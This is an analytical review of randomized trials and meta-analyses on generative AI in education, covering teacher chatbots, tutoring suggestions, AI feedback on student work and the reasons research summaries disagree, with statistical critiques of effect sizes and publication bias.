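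Chan and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding comparison, in which 134 university students spent 14 days either discussing their social dilemmas with an AI companion or writing about them in a journal. One companion affirmed what students said, another asked empathic questions, and a third gave general support. All three improved students' confidence in dealing with other people (social self-efficacy) by similar amounts. The affirming companion improved positive moods the most, while the questioning companion reduced negative moods the most and produced the widest range of social and emotional gains.

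If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 33 students. A comparison between two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more, so another trial could easily rank the companions differently.

Both trials also measured many outcomes, which raises the risk of chance findings. The Flourish results cover at least ten. If an app had no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

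1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the outcomes were unrelated, chance alone would produce three or more significant results only about 1% of the time, so Flourish's improvements would probably not all be due to chance. But students who feel they belong also tend to feel less lonely. If less lonely students happened to end up in the app group, several outcomes could look better at once.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing one main outcome in advance or setting a stricter threshold for significance. Kreijkes and colleagues compared students' experiences in 14 ways, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 14. The chatbot's advantages in enjoyment and perceived helpfulness were still significant. In Gardella and colleagues' study, scores fell 19 points more between the first session and the retest on tasks students had done with Copilot. That difference was significant on its own (p = 0.015)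 but not after correction (p = 0.054). If researchers repeated the Flourish trial with loneliness chosen in advance as the main outcome, a second improvement would be much harder to attribute to chance.

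## What happens when teachers and tutors use AI?

AI can save teachers time, help tutors teach better, and get more comments to students, but there is little evidence that this raises scores on later tests. The table lists the review's main trials of generative AI for educators. None found a significant gain on a later test, and in one trial students lost motivation.

| What the AI did | Who used it | Change in their work | Change for students |
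|---|---|---|---|
| Helped plan science lessons | 259 teachers, England | 31% less planning time | Not reported |
| Produced teaching materials | 193 teachers, Türkiye | Teachers handed over much of the writing | Lower motivation, no average change in exam scores |
| Suggested replies during tutoring | 782 tutors, United States | More guiding questions | More passed a test at the end of the lesson, but no significant gain by the end of the year |
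| Suggested comments on essays | 11 teaching assistants, United States | Nearly twice as many comments | Better revisions, no significant gain on a later test |
| Drafted comments on homework | 11 teaching assistants, United States | Comments on 11 more submissions in every 100 | Comments rated as equally useful |
| Summarized homework results | 874 teachers, United States | No significant change in recorded behavior | More assignments completed, no significant gain in scores |

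### Less time on lesson plans

Roy and colleagues (2024) studied 259 science teachers of students aged 11 to 13 at 68 schools in England. For ten weeks, some of them planned lessons with ChatGPT and a guide to using it. Walker and colleagues report that these teachers saved an average of 25 minutes a week, or 31% of their planning time, which implies a fall from about 81 minutes to 56. They mostly used ChatGPT to write questions and quizzes, and the quality of their lesson plans did not detectably fall.

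Over a 39-week school year, that saving adds up to about 16 hours, which is welcome but less than 1% of the working hours of a teacher who works 50 hours a week. A lesson plan can also read well and still bore a class, so schools need to know how these plans affect students.

### A chatbot for teachers in Türkiye

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied teachers' use of AI in a chain of 14 private middle and high schools in spring 2025. They gave some teachers a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and drew on Türkiye's national curriculum. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an Australian essay on AI in schools, the chatbot had ready-made options for tasks such as writing exams, correcting misconceptions and adapting lessons for different students. Teachers also got an hour of training.

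The researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments instead of individual teachers, because colleagues in a department often share materials. Some departments taught as usual, some got the chatbot, and some got the chatbot plus weekly emails about how much they used it. The analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 students.

Sungu and colleagues report the motivation result in their abstract. The figures in the right-hand column come from Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, a critical essay on the trial.

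| Outcome | All students | Students of lower-performing teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.11 SD | – |
| Confidence | Lower, but uncertain | −0.183 SD |
| Exam scores | No significant change | −0.129 SD |

Intrinsic motivation means wanting to learn something for its own sake. Students rated courses taught with the chatbot as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. A fall of 0.11 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. That is a small change for one student, but it matters more if it affects all of a teacher's classes.

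In most places, Walker and colleagues write that the chatbot reduced students' confidence, but in their conclusion they call the reduction "marginal." "Marginal" is more accurate for students as a whole, because Sungu and colleagues claim a significant fall only among students of lower-performing teachers.

In about two thirds of their conversations with the chatbot, the teachers asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% of the conversations were about teaching itself, such as how to correct a misconception. The median conversation had two prompts from the teacher, so most teachers seem to have accepted the chatbot's answers without asking for many changes.

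Sungu told the Hechinger Report that teachers who use AI-generated material lose their "personal voice" and their lessons become more uniform (FutureEd republished the column as *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*). Kirschner adds that teachers learn how to explain a topic by choosing the examples and working out where students will go wrong. A teacher who skips that work may be less prepared, much like a student who has a chatbot do the homework. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyze the materials, and they could not see how much teachers edited them outside the chatbot.

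### How far can the Turkish result be trusted?

The trial was randomized and took place in ordinary classes. Outsiders set the exams, so differences in how teachers grade cannot explain the results. But several details limit the conclusions the trial supports.

Teachers without the chatbot could use other AI tools, so the trial compares the chatbot with whatever teachers would otherwise have used, rather than with no AI. Sungu thinks this makes the harm look smaller than it is, which is likely if many of the other teachers were also generating their materials with AI. Motivation fell most among students whose teachers already used AI heavily. This is slightly odd, because one more chatbot should have changed those teachers' habits the least, unless they also used the new one the most.

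The researchers surveyed students about motivation only at the end. Random assignment should balance the groups on average, but with 85 departments, chance could have put a few more of the dull courses in the chatbot group. An earlier survey would have let them adjust for such a difference.

The exam results have a different problem, which is that many students scored near the top. Suppose a strong student could answer 25 questions correctly but the exam has only 20. If the chatbot makes lessons worse and the student can answer only 22, the student still scores 20 out of 20. The exam would show the harm only among weaker students, even if everyone had learned less. It would also hide any gains among the strongest students.

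It is also unclear whether the "lower-performing teachers" were worse at teaching. The researchers identified them by comparing their students' earlier results with those of other teachers' students in the same department. Unless the comparison fully accounted for which students each teacher had, a good teacher with a difficult class could end up in the lower group. The losses may therefore be due more to having weaker students than to poor teaching.

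The trial is good evidence that giving teachers this chatbot with an hour of training made lessons slightly less motivating. The evidence that weaker teachers caused the fall in exam scores is less convincing.

### Would it help to hide the AI from students?

On social media, Meltzer's Chalkbeat article had a title advising teachers not to let "the kids know" and a summary saying that motivation can suffer when students know their teachers used AI. The article's own headline makes only the more cautious claim that AI might help teachers more than students.

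The advice does not follow from the Turkish trial. The students' motivation fell even though nobody had told them about the chatbot. Some may have guessed, but the trial did not compare students who knew with students who didn't. The nearest evidence in the review is Morris and Maes's experiment, in which labeling AI feedback as human had no significant benefit. If Sungu is right that the materials were bland, rewriting them would help more than hiding their source.

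### Live suggestions for tutors

Tutor CoPilot, the tool that Wang and colleagues (including Loeb, one of the review's authors) tested in 2024, helps tutors with a much smaller task, replying to a student. The tutors in the study taught math online, mainly by text chat, to students in grades 3 to 8 who had fallen behind. If a student writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 because 35 is bigger than 4, a new tutor might just reply "try again." With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor can click a button and get a suggested reply, such as asking the student to write both numbers in hundredths.

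The software removes names, then sends up to ten recent messages to a language model. The model's instructions are based on how experienced teachers reasoned aloud about students' mistakes. The tutor can pick a different strategy, such as a simpler question or a worked example, and can edit the suggested reply before sending it.

The researchers randomly chose which of 900 tutors would have the tool, and 782 of the 900 taught at least one session in the study. At the end of a lesson, students had to pass a short test, called an exit ticket, before moving on to the next topic.

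| Tutors | Exit tickets passed without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask guiding questions and less likely to give away the answer. In interviews, some tutors complained that its suggestions were too advanced for their students. Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool costs $20 per tutor per year.

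Walker and colleagues give the gain as 4 to 14 percentage points. The lower figure is the effect of giving a tutor access to the tool, and the higher one is the estimated effect in the 29% of sessions where the tutor used it (4 / 0.29 ≈ 14). The 14-point estimate is too high if tutors learned from the tool's suggestions and taught better even in sessions where they didn't use it.

The lack of a significant gain on end-of-year math tests is unsurprising, because the analysis covers only 4,136 sessions for 1,787 students, an average of little more than two each. The researchers also randomized tutors instead of students, so the same student could work with tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. The trial shows that live suggestions can improve a single lesson, but it would take a year-long trial that randomizes students to show whether the benefit accumulates over many lessons.

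### Why did weaker tutors gain while students of weaker teachers lost?

Walker and colleagues suggest that the tools, the tasks and the expertise needed to use them may explain the different results. The two trials differ in at least five ways that could have affected the results.

| Difference | Tutors in the United States | Teachers in Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
| Source of teaching expertise | Suggestions modeled on expert teachers | Mostly up to the teacher to ask for it |
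| Ease of checking | One short message, and the student soon replies | Whole documents, prepared before the lesson |
| What the AI replaced | Often generic praise or a given-away answer | The teacher's own preparation |
| Training | Real examples and role-play with a partner | One hour |
| Test | Immediately after the lesson | Exam at the end of the semester |

The third difference seems the most important. A tutor with ten seconds to reply can't prepare much anyway, so even a mediocre suggestion may improve the reply. A teacher planning next week's lesson has time to think, but a chatbot makes it easy to skip that thinking. A weaker teacher may also be less able to spot a poor worksheet, while a tutor can quickly see from the student's reply that a suggestion has failed.

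The last difference could mean that the results don't conflict. Tutor CoPilot might have shown no benefit for weaker tutors if their students had taken an end-of-semester exam, and the Turkish chatbot might have looked harmless if students had taken a quiz after each lesson. The trials also define weakness differently, since the tutoring company rated tutors by watching their sessions.

A single trial could test the first and third explanations. Researchers would observe teachers' lessons to rate them, then randomly assign them to four versions of a planning tool:

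| | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with expert teaching strategies |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the materials | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Teacher writes them, AI suggests changes | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Students of weaker teachers should do better with versions 2 and 4 if built-in expertise is what matters, and with versions 3 and 4 if teachers need to do their own preparation. A fifth group without any tool would show whether each version helps or harms.

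The trial would have to be large, because showing that an effect differs between weaker and stronger teachers takes about four times as many teachers as finding an overall effect of the same size. Trials of a single tool are easier to run. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026), for example, compares schools in Bogotá with and without an AI lesson-planning platform for math teachers. Such a trial can show whether one tool works, but not which of these explanations is right.

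### More comments on students' work

Two of the new American studies gave AI suggestions to teaching assistants marking university work. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied an economics course in which 354 students wrote two essays and revised each after getting comments. For each point in the marking guide, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had covered the point and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could use the comment, change it or ignore it. Each of the 11 teaching assistants had this help for only one of the two essays.

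With AI, the assistants wrote an average of 10.5 comments per first draft on the first assignment, compared with 6.6 without it. On the second assignment, they wrote 15.1 with AI and 7.5 without it. They spent about as long on grading either way.

Students who got the AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions. Their scores were five percentage points higher after adjustment for their first drafts and other differences, which is equivalent to covering about two more items in the marking guide. The reported effect of 0.50 SD looks too high, because scores on the final drafts had an SD of 17 points, which makes a five-point gain about 0.3 SD. Lu and colleagues may have divided by the smaller variation left after their adjustments.

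Another problem is that GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same method that produced the suggestions. If it wrongly judges that an essay fails to explain who pays a tax, the student gets a comment about this and adds a sentence. GPT-4o then awards the point, even though a human might have given it to the first draft. Students without AI suggestions would not get this advantage. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of GPT-4o's judgments, which suggests it is generally accurate but does not show that its errors affected both groups equally. People could settle this by scoring a few hundred of the revisions without knowing which comments each student had received.

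Human graders scored the later test without knowing which group each student was in, and found no significant difference between the groups. The analysis adjusts for the quality of the revision, which could hide learning that came from revising. But it can't have hidden much, because in the same analysis a revision that scored five points higher went with a test score only about half a point higher (0.09 × 5 = 0.45). Better comments helped students improve the essay they were revising, but there was little sign that they learned more economics.

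*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI drafts would lead teaching assistants to comment on more student answers in a machine learning course, where comments were optional and had been rare. After an assistant graded an answer, a browser extension randomly showed either a draft comment by OpenAI's o4-mini model or nothing. Across about 2,800 submissions, drafts raised the share that got a comment by 10.8 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 32%.

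Assistants in this course spent 10.55 seconds longer per submission when they had an AI draft, because they commented more often and had to read the drafts. Walker and colleagues write in their summary that educators with AI drafts or suggestions gave more and better feedback "without spending more time on the task," but that is true only of the economics course. For 100 submissions, the difference comes to almost 18 minutes for about 11 extra comments, or around 100 seconds each. Many instructors would accept the extra time, but they should not expect to save any.

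Students rated comments written with and without AI as equally useful. Experts who compared pairs of comments without knowing which had involved AI generally preferred the AI-assisted ones because they were more specific. The assistants wrote fewer comments as the semester went on, with or without drafts, but the gap between the two remained. Mahinpei and colleagues did not test whether students learned more from the extra comments.

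### Is AI feedback as good as a teacher's?

In a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2026), 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 got comments on an English essay from either a teacher or GPT-4. Walker and colleagues report no significant difference in the students' revisions or later writing. In a trial by Zhao and colleagues (2026), 197 American college students got comments written by either GPT-5 or a human educator, and the two groups' learning gains were "statistically equivalent."

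The second claim is stronger than the first, since a study can find no significant difference simply because it is small. To claim equivalence, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and show that the true difference probably lies within it. They usually do this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within the margin.

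The table uses made-up results and a margin of 0.20 SD in either direction.

| Students | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 SD | −0.21 to 0.25 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 0.12 SD | 0.05 to 0.19 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 0.40 SD | 0.17 to 0.63 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the researchers did not find a difference, but they also did not show that AI is as good as a teacher. In the third row, they found a real difference and showed that it is smaller than the one they cared about.

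The German result is like the one in the first row. Meyer and colleagues split the AI group into students who got their comments immediately and students who had to wait. If the three groups were equal in size, comparing any two would probably not detect a difference smaller than about 0.35 SD. German teachers might therefore be noticeably better or worse than GPT-4 at helping students write.

The American result depends on its equivalence margin, which Walker and colleagues do not give. With 197 students and no adjustment for earlier scores, the 90% interval would extend about 0.23 SD on each side of the observed difference. The researchers could then show equivalence only with a margin wider than 0.23 SD, which is more than the 0.15 SD gain from adaptive practice in Taiwan. Adjusting for a good pretest would allow a narrower margin.

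The educator's comments were also prewritten, whereas GPT-5 responded to each student in real time with text, slides and optional audio. A teacher who read each answer might have done better. The comparison is still fair for a college that already relies on prewritten comments.

Ferman and colleagues (2021) tested what human graders add to automated essay feedback in a trial that covered about 19,000 students in 178 Brazilian public schools for a school year. Some students got feedback from software alone, some from software and human graders, and some got neither. Software feedback raised essay scores. Adding human graders did not raise them further, although students thought the feedback was better with graders involved. This suggests that schools with good automated feedback might get more from their graders by giving them other work. The trial does not show that software beats teachers,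 because no group got feedback from humans alone, and the software was older than today's chatbots.

### Reports on students and on teaching

AI can also help teachers notice what is going on in their classes. Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 874 American teachers who used ASSISTments, an online homework platform. For eight weeks, all of them could see the usual reports on their students' work, and some could also request an AI summary that listed common mistakes, students who needed help and ideas for what to teach next. According to Walker and colleagues, students whose teachers had the summaries started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not significantly improve.

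It is unclear how the summaries had this effect, because the teachers' recorded behavior on the platform did not change significantly. Perhaps the teachers had conversations with students in class, where the software could not record them. The result could also be due to chance.

The flat scores may hide some progress. Suppose 80 students would normally finish an assignment, with an average score of 70, and a reminder gets five weaker students to finish it too, with an average of 50. The average falls to 68.8 even though nobody has done worse. A test taken by every student, including those who skip their homework, would avoid this problem.

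An older trial of a similar idea found larger benefits. Kim and colleagues (2021) gave home tutors in South Korea weekly AI reports on their students' progress for 12 weeks, and the students' performance improved significantly. A home tutor has far fewer students than a classroom teacher and can more easily act on a report about one of them. But some tutors found the technology overwhelming, and their students benefited less.

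Two trials by Demszky and colleagues gave educators automated feedback on their teaching. In the first (2023), 414 instructors on an online platform for high school students got reports on how well they picked up on students' ideas. The instructors picked up on these ideas 10% more and talked 5% less, and students had a better experience of the program. In the second (2025), software analyzed in-person lessons by 369 American math and science teachers and sent them feedback through an app and weekly emails. Over five months, the teachers asked 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, but the researchers found no effect on how much students talked or how well they reasoned.

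A 20% increase may be too small to matter to students, since a teacher who used to ask five such questions in a lesson would now ask six. The change is still useful if it lasts, because the feedback is automatic and a human coach could not observe every lesson.

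## Why do other summaries of the research disagree?

Other summaries of the research on AI and learning range from an average effect of about zero to a gain of half a standard deviation (SD) in math. They differ mainly because they include different studies, count different outcomes as learning, and compare AI with different alternatives. They also combine results in different ways, and many of the most positive summaries contain serious errors.

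### Thirty-nine positive meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of many studies into one estimate. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, examined 14 of them in the preprint *Presumed Effective* (2026) and found serious problems in every one.

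Some of the problems were easy to spot. O'Neill found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Some of the underlying studies cited papers on generative AI supposedly published before the technology was available to the public.

Other studies could not show whether AI helps people learn. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. In another, people who chatted with a bot reported less anxiety, which is not a measure of learning. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post republished by the National Education Policy Center, Ben Williamson quotes O'Neill as saying that none of the 14 had "a coherent construct", meaning a clear definition of what they averaged.

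At the webinar where O'Neill presented the audit, Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, said it would be just as odd to ask whether math education works, since the answer depends on how it is taught.

One prominent meta-analysis has been retracted. Wang and Fan, of Hangzhou Normal University in China, combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported large benefits in May 2025. Six days later, František Bartoš and colleagues posted a reanalysis of the same data that pointed to substantial publication bias, but it got much less attention. Two Norwegian researchers later complained to the journal, and its editors retracted the paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. By then, other researchers had cited it hundreds of times. The headline of 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* is slightly misleading, because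 the paper appeared in a different journal from the same publisher, Springer Nature.

### How publication bias inflates an average

Publication bias occurs when studies with favorable results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Suppose ten teams test a chatbot that truly raises scores by 0.10 SD. Each trial has about 100 students, so chance moves the results around:

−0.25, −0.15, −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50

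The average across all the trials is 0.10 SD, which is the true effect. But if journals publish only the four trials with the largest gains, a meta-analysis of the published trials will give 0.33 SD, more than three times as large. Adding more trials will not correct the overestimate if journals select them the same way.

O'Neill found that two thirds of education journals' calls for papers on AI specifically invited research on its benefits. This could discourage researchers from submitting studies that found harm or no effect.

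Reviewers can't include results that were never released, but statisticians can look for signs that some are missing. A small trial has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. If journals reject results that aren't significant, the small trials they publish will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. Statisticians can use this pattern to estimate what the average would have been if every trial had been published, although the estimate depends on their assumptions.

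Bartoš and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), with 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias, and correcting for it cut the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196 SD. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true average, ran from zero to 0.32 SD. Studies from before 2023 gave similar results to later ones, so the problem predates ChatGPT.

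### Why an average can't predict the next result

Even an accurate average may be a poor guide for a school, because the effect of AI can differ greatly from one study to another. Suppose the average effect of many AI tools is 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.05 SD, and the true effects of individual tools have a spread of 0.30 SD around that average. The confidence interval describes the average:

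0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.10 to 0.30 SD

A school that is about to try a new tool needs the prediction interval, which also includes the spread between tools:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.30² + 0.05²) ≈ −0.40 to 0.80 SD

The average is clearly positive, but about a quarter of the tools would lower scores.

Bartoš and colleagues report a prediction interval from −1.52 to 1.91 SD. An effect at the bottom of that range would move a middle-ranked student to about the 6th percentile, and one at the top would move the same student to about the 97th. Real tools are unlikely to differ that much. The range is probably so wide partly because the studies measured very different things, some of them badly. Bartoš and colleagues also looked for types of study with consistent benefits and found none.

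O'Neill is now working on a new meta-analysis. The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), a later printing of Barshay's column, gives a preliminary calculation in which the results of 44 well-designed experiments ranged from very helpful to very harmful and averaged roughly zero. AI could still make a large difference in individual classrooms even if the average is zero, because large gains in some could cancel out large losses in others.

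Susanna Loeb, who co-wrote the Stanford review, said at the webinar with O'Neill and Tipton that it was too early for a meta-analysis to be useful to school leaders. That helps explain why the review has no overall average.

### A math estimate that rose from 0.31 to 0.52 SD

A narrower meta-analysis can avoid some of these problems. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) covers only mathematics and only experiments in which the comparison group did not use generative AI. It is a "living" meta-analysis, which means the researchers search for new studies and publish a new version every two months. They also publish their corrections. In November 2026, they removed one study because they had misclassified its comparison group, and another because it used a different team's data without acknowledgment.

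The estimated benefit was 0.31 SD in the first version, from January 2026, and 0.57 SD in the September version, which Stanford SCALE lists in its repository. In the November version, which includes 37 studies and 6,061 participants, the estimate is 0.52 SD (credible interval 0.32 to 0.72).

That is much higher than the estimates from the larger American school studies, which ranged from zero to 0.12 SD. Strohmaier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but the evidence against it is weak. Allowing for possible bias barely changed their estimate, to 0.50 SD, but widened the interval to between zero and 0.72 SD. Only 20 of the 37 studies were randomized. The 12 that randomized individual students averaged 0.35 SD, but this lower figure could be due to chance, because the eight that randomized whole groups averaged 0.70 SD.

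The way the team calculates effects may also contribute to the disagreement. Where possible, they divide the difference in students' gains by the standard deviation (SD) of pretest scores. Suppose students with AI gain 10 points more than other students. Most students know little about a new topic before they study it, so their pretest scores are close together, with an SD of 8 points. Afterward, the SD is 16. The same 10 points is an effect of 1.25 SD when divided by the pretest SD, and 0.63 SD when divided by the posttest SD.

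The November version also suggests that the effect depends on the role AI plays:

| Difference between studies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Both groups had a teacher | 0.68 SD |
| Neither group had a teacher | 0.21 SD |
| AI replaced the teacher | 0.09 SD |
| One hour of use | 0.39 SD |
| Each doubling of the time | 0.14 SD more |

AI plausibly works better alongside a teacher, but only four studies replaced the teacher, and they may differ from the studies with teachers in many other ways. The figures for time are harder to believe because they imply that 12 hours of use would raise scores by about 0.9 SD, more than three times the gain from a similar amount of use in Sierra Leone.

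The trial of the NUMI math tutor in Tennessee shows how much the method of averaging matters. It can't be among the 37 studies, because 6,327 students took its delayed test, more than all 37 studies had between them. The tutor's average effect was about zero. Suppose someone added this trial to the 37:

- If every study counted equally, the average would fall from 0.52 to 0.51 SD (37 × 0.52 / 38).
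- If every student counted equally, it would fall to about 0.25 SD (6,061 × 0.52 / 12,388).

Strohmaier and colleagues use a method closer to the first. This is reasonable when effects vary widely, because a huge trial of one tutor is weak evidence about other tutors. But dozens of small studies can then easily outweigh the largest trial in American schools.

Learning gains were smaller in programming than in math. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), the average effect on learning stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD when the researchers left out one study at a time, and they found no sign of publication bias. Beginners can use generative AI to get a working program without understanding it, which might explain the difference. But the studies in the two meta-analyses also differ in students' ages and how students used AI.

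### What does a count of 75 studies show?

Harvard economist David Deming took a simpler approach in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026). He read 75 studies, most of them randomized trials, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null, and 10 negative. At the start of the year, he had found only a few good studies, which showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. The newer studies made him more hopeful. He now thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for students who do their own thinking first, which is close to the Stanford review's conclusion.

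Deming argues that publication bias is not a serious problem in this collection. Researchers preregister a study by publicly posting their plan before they know the results, which makes disappointing results harder to hide. Deming could confirm that 14 of the 75 studies were preregistered. Nine of those 14 were positive (64%), almost the same share as in the whole collection (65%).

The match is reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out serious bias. Nine of the 14 found a benefit, so the true share among preregistered studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. If the true share were only half, a sample of 14 would still include nine or more positive results about a fifth of the time.

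A more basic problem is that Deming could read only studies whose results were public. If a company registers a trial, dislikes the results and never releases them, the plan stays in the registry but the trial doesn't appear among the 75. A better test would be to list every registered trial of AI in education that should have finished by now and check how many have reported results.

Bias can also affect the size of the gains without changing the share of positive studies. If nine of 14 preregistered studies found gains averaging 0.10 SD, and 40 of the other 61 found gains averaging 0.40 SD, the shares of positive studies would still be nearly equal, at 64% and 66%.

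Deming suggests that any bias is more likely to favor negative studies, because they get most of the media attention. But journalists can cover only the studies that researchers release, so findings of harm could get heavy coverage even if many null results were never published.

A count also leaves out how much students gained or lost. Suppose the 49 positive studies found an average gain of 0.20 SD and the 16 mixed or null ones averaged zero. The 10 negative studies would then need an average loss of 0.98 SD for all 75 to average zero, as O'Neill's 44 experiments roughly do. That is larger than the loss of about 0.7 SD among the Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT. So O'Neill and Deming probably included different studies or measured success differently, rather than describing the same results in different ways. Deming's collection covers feedback and writing as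 well as learning, so a study in which AI improved students' essays might count as positive even if the students learned nothing.

### Which studies get in?

The table compares the main summaries.

| Summary | Evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | 52 causal studies | Written findings, no average | Better for learning support than for producing work, but not consistently helpful |
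| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses | Average corrected for publication bias | 0.20 SD |
| O'Neill | 44 experiments | Average, preliminary | About zero |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 studies of math | Average, updated every two months | 0.52 SD |
| Deming | 75 studies, mostly randomized | Count | 65% positive |

The Stanford team focused its search on preprints, while Strohmaier and colleagues also searched Scopus, a large database of journals and conference papers. This may be why the two reviews cover students of different ages. None of the 28 new student studies in the Stanford review included children below grade 5, but 12 of the 37 math studies that Strohmaier and colleagues found were in primary schools or preschools. The average effect in those 12 studies was 0.83 SD, which seems implausibly large for AI lessons with young children. The Stanford team could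 still usefully check them for its next edition, because its review barely covers this age group.

*Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Harvard resource that recommends uses of AI suited to children's ages and the skills they are developing. The resource draws on almost 100 times as many studies as the Stanford review, but that doesn't necessarily make its evidence better. The Stanford team found only about 300 randomized trials and quasi-experiments among 1,686 papers, so most of Harvard's 5,000 studies are unlikely to be experiments with generative AI. Other research can still be useful. Studies of how children learn to read, for example, can help a teacher decide which steps a six-year-old should practice without help, but they can't show how much that child would learn from a particular chatbot.

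### What counts as learning, and compared with what?

Two summaries can disagree about the same experiment if they use different outcomes. In the Turkish math trial, students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse on the unaided exam. A researcher using the practice scores would record a large benefit, while one using the exam scores would record harm. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* identifies the choice of outcome as a major weakness of meta-analyses of AI in education.

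The comparison group matters just as much. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in two meta-analyses of ChatGPT, including the one by Wang and Fan. According to NEPC, they found that most of the studies didn't give the ChatGPT group and the comparison group comparable teaching. If only the ChatGPT group gets extra exercises and feedback, for instance, the exercises could explain its higher scores.

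*ChatGPT in Education*, a critique of the other meta-analysis, sets three conditions for an interpretable result: researchers should describe exactly what the AI group did, describe what the comparison group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the experiments it checked met all three. Averaging the rest produces a number that looks precise, but nobody can clearly state what it measures.

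### Three trials missing from the review

Three well-known trials with positive results appear in neither of the Stanford review's tables. Walker and colleagues do not explain why, but they acknowledge that their search may miss papers published in journals or elsewhere.

| Trial | Students with AI | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard | Studied a physics lesson at home with an AI tutor | Took the same lesson in an active-learning class | Students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor |
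| Henkel and colleagues (2024), Ghana | Spent an extra hour a week with a math chatbot for eight months | Usual math lessons only | Gain of 0.37 SD |
| World Bank (2025), Nigeria | Attended after-school English sessions with a chatbot for six weeks | No after-school sessions | Gain of about 0.3 SD |

These three studies tested different things, but a count like Deming's would treat them all as successes. The Harvard trial is the toughest test of AI because it compared the tutor with good classroom teaching on the same topic. The trial covered two lessons, and each student took one with the tutor and the other in class, so differences between students can't easily explain the result. But the students were tested right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

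In Ghana and Nigeria, students who used AI also got extra study time. Their gains show that the AI sessions were better than no extra sessions, but an extra hour with a textbook or a teacher might have helped too. The Nigerian test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, and students who had just spent six weeks using a chatbot had an obvious advantage on the digital and AI questions. The overall gain is therefore a poor measure of how much English they learned.

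Including the three trials would not have overturned the review's main finding, because the results for AI learning support would still have been mixed. But the evidence would have looked more hopeful, especially from schools in poorer countries. The Ghanaian and Nigerian results are less relevant to an American school with a full timetable, where students would probably have to give up another lesson to use the AI.
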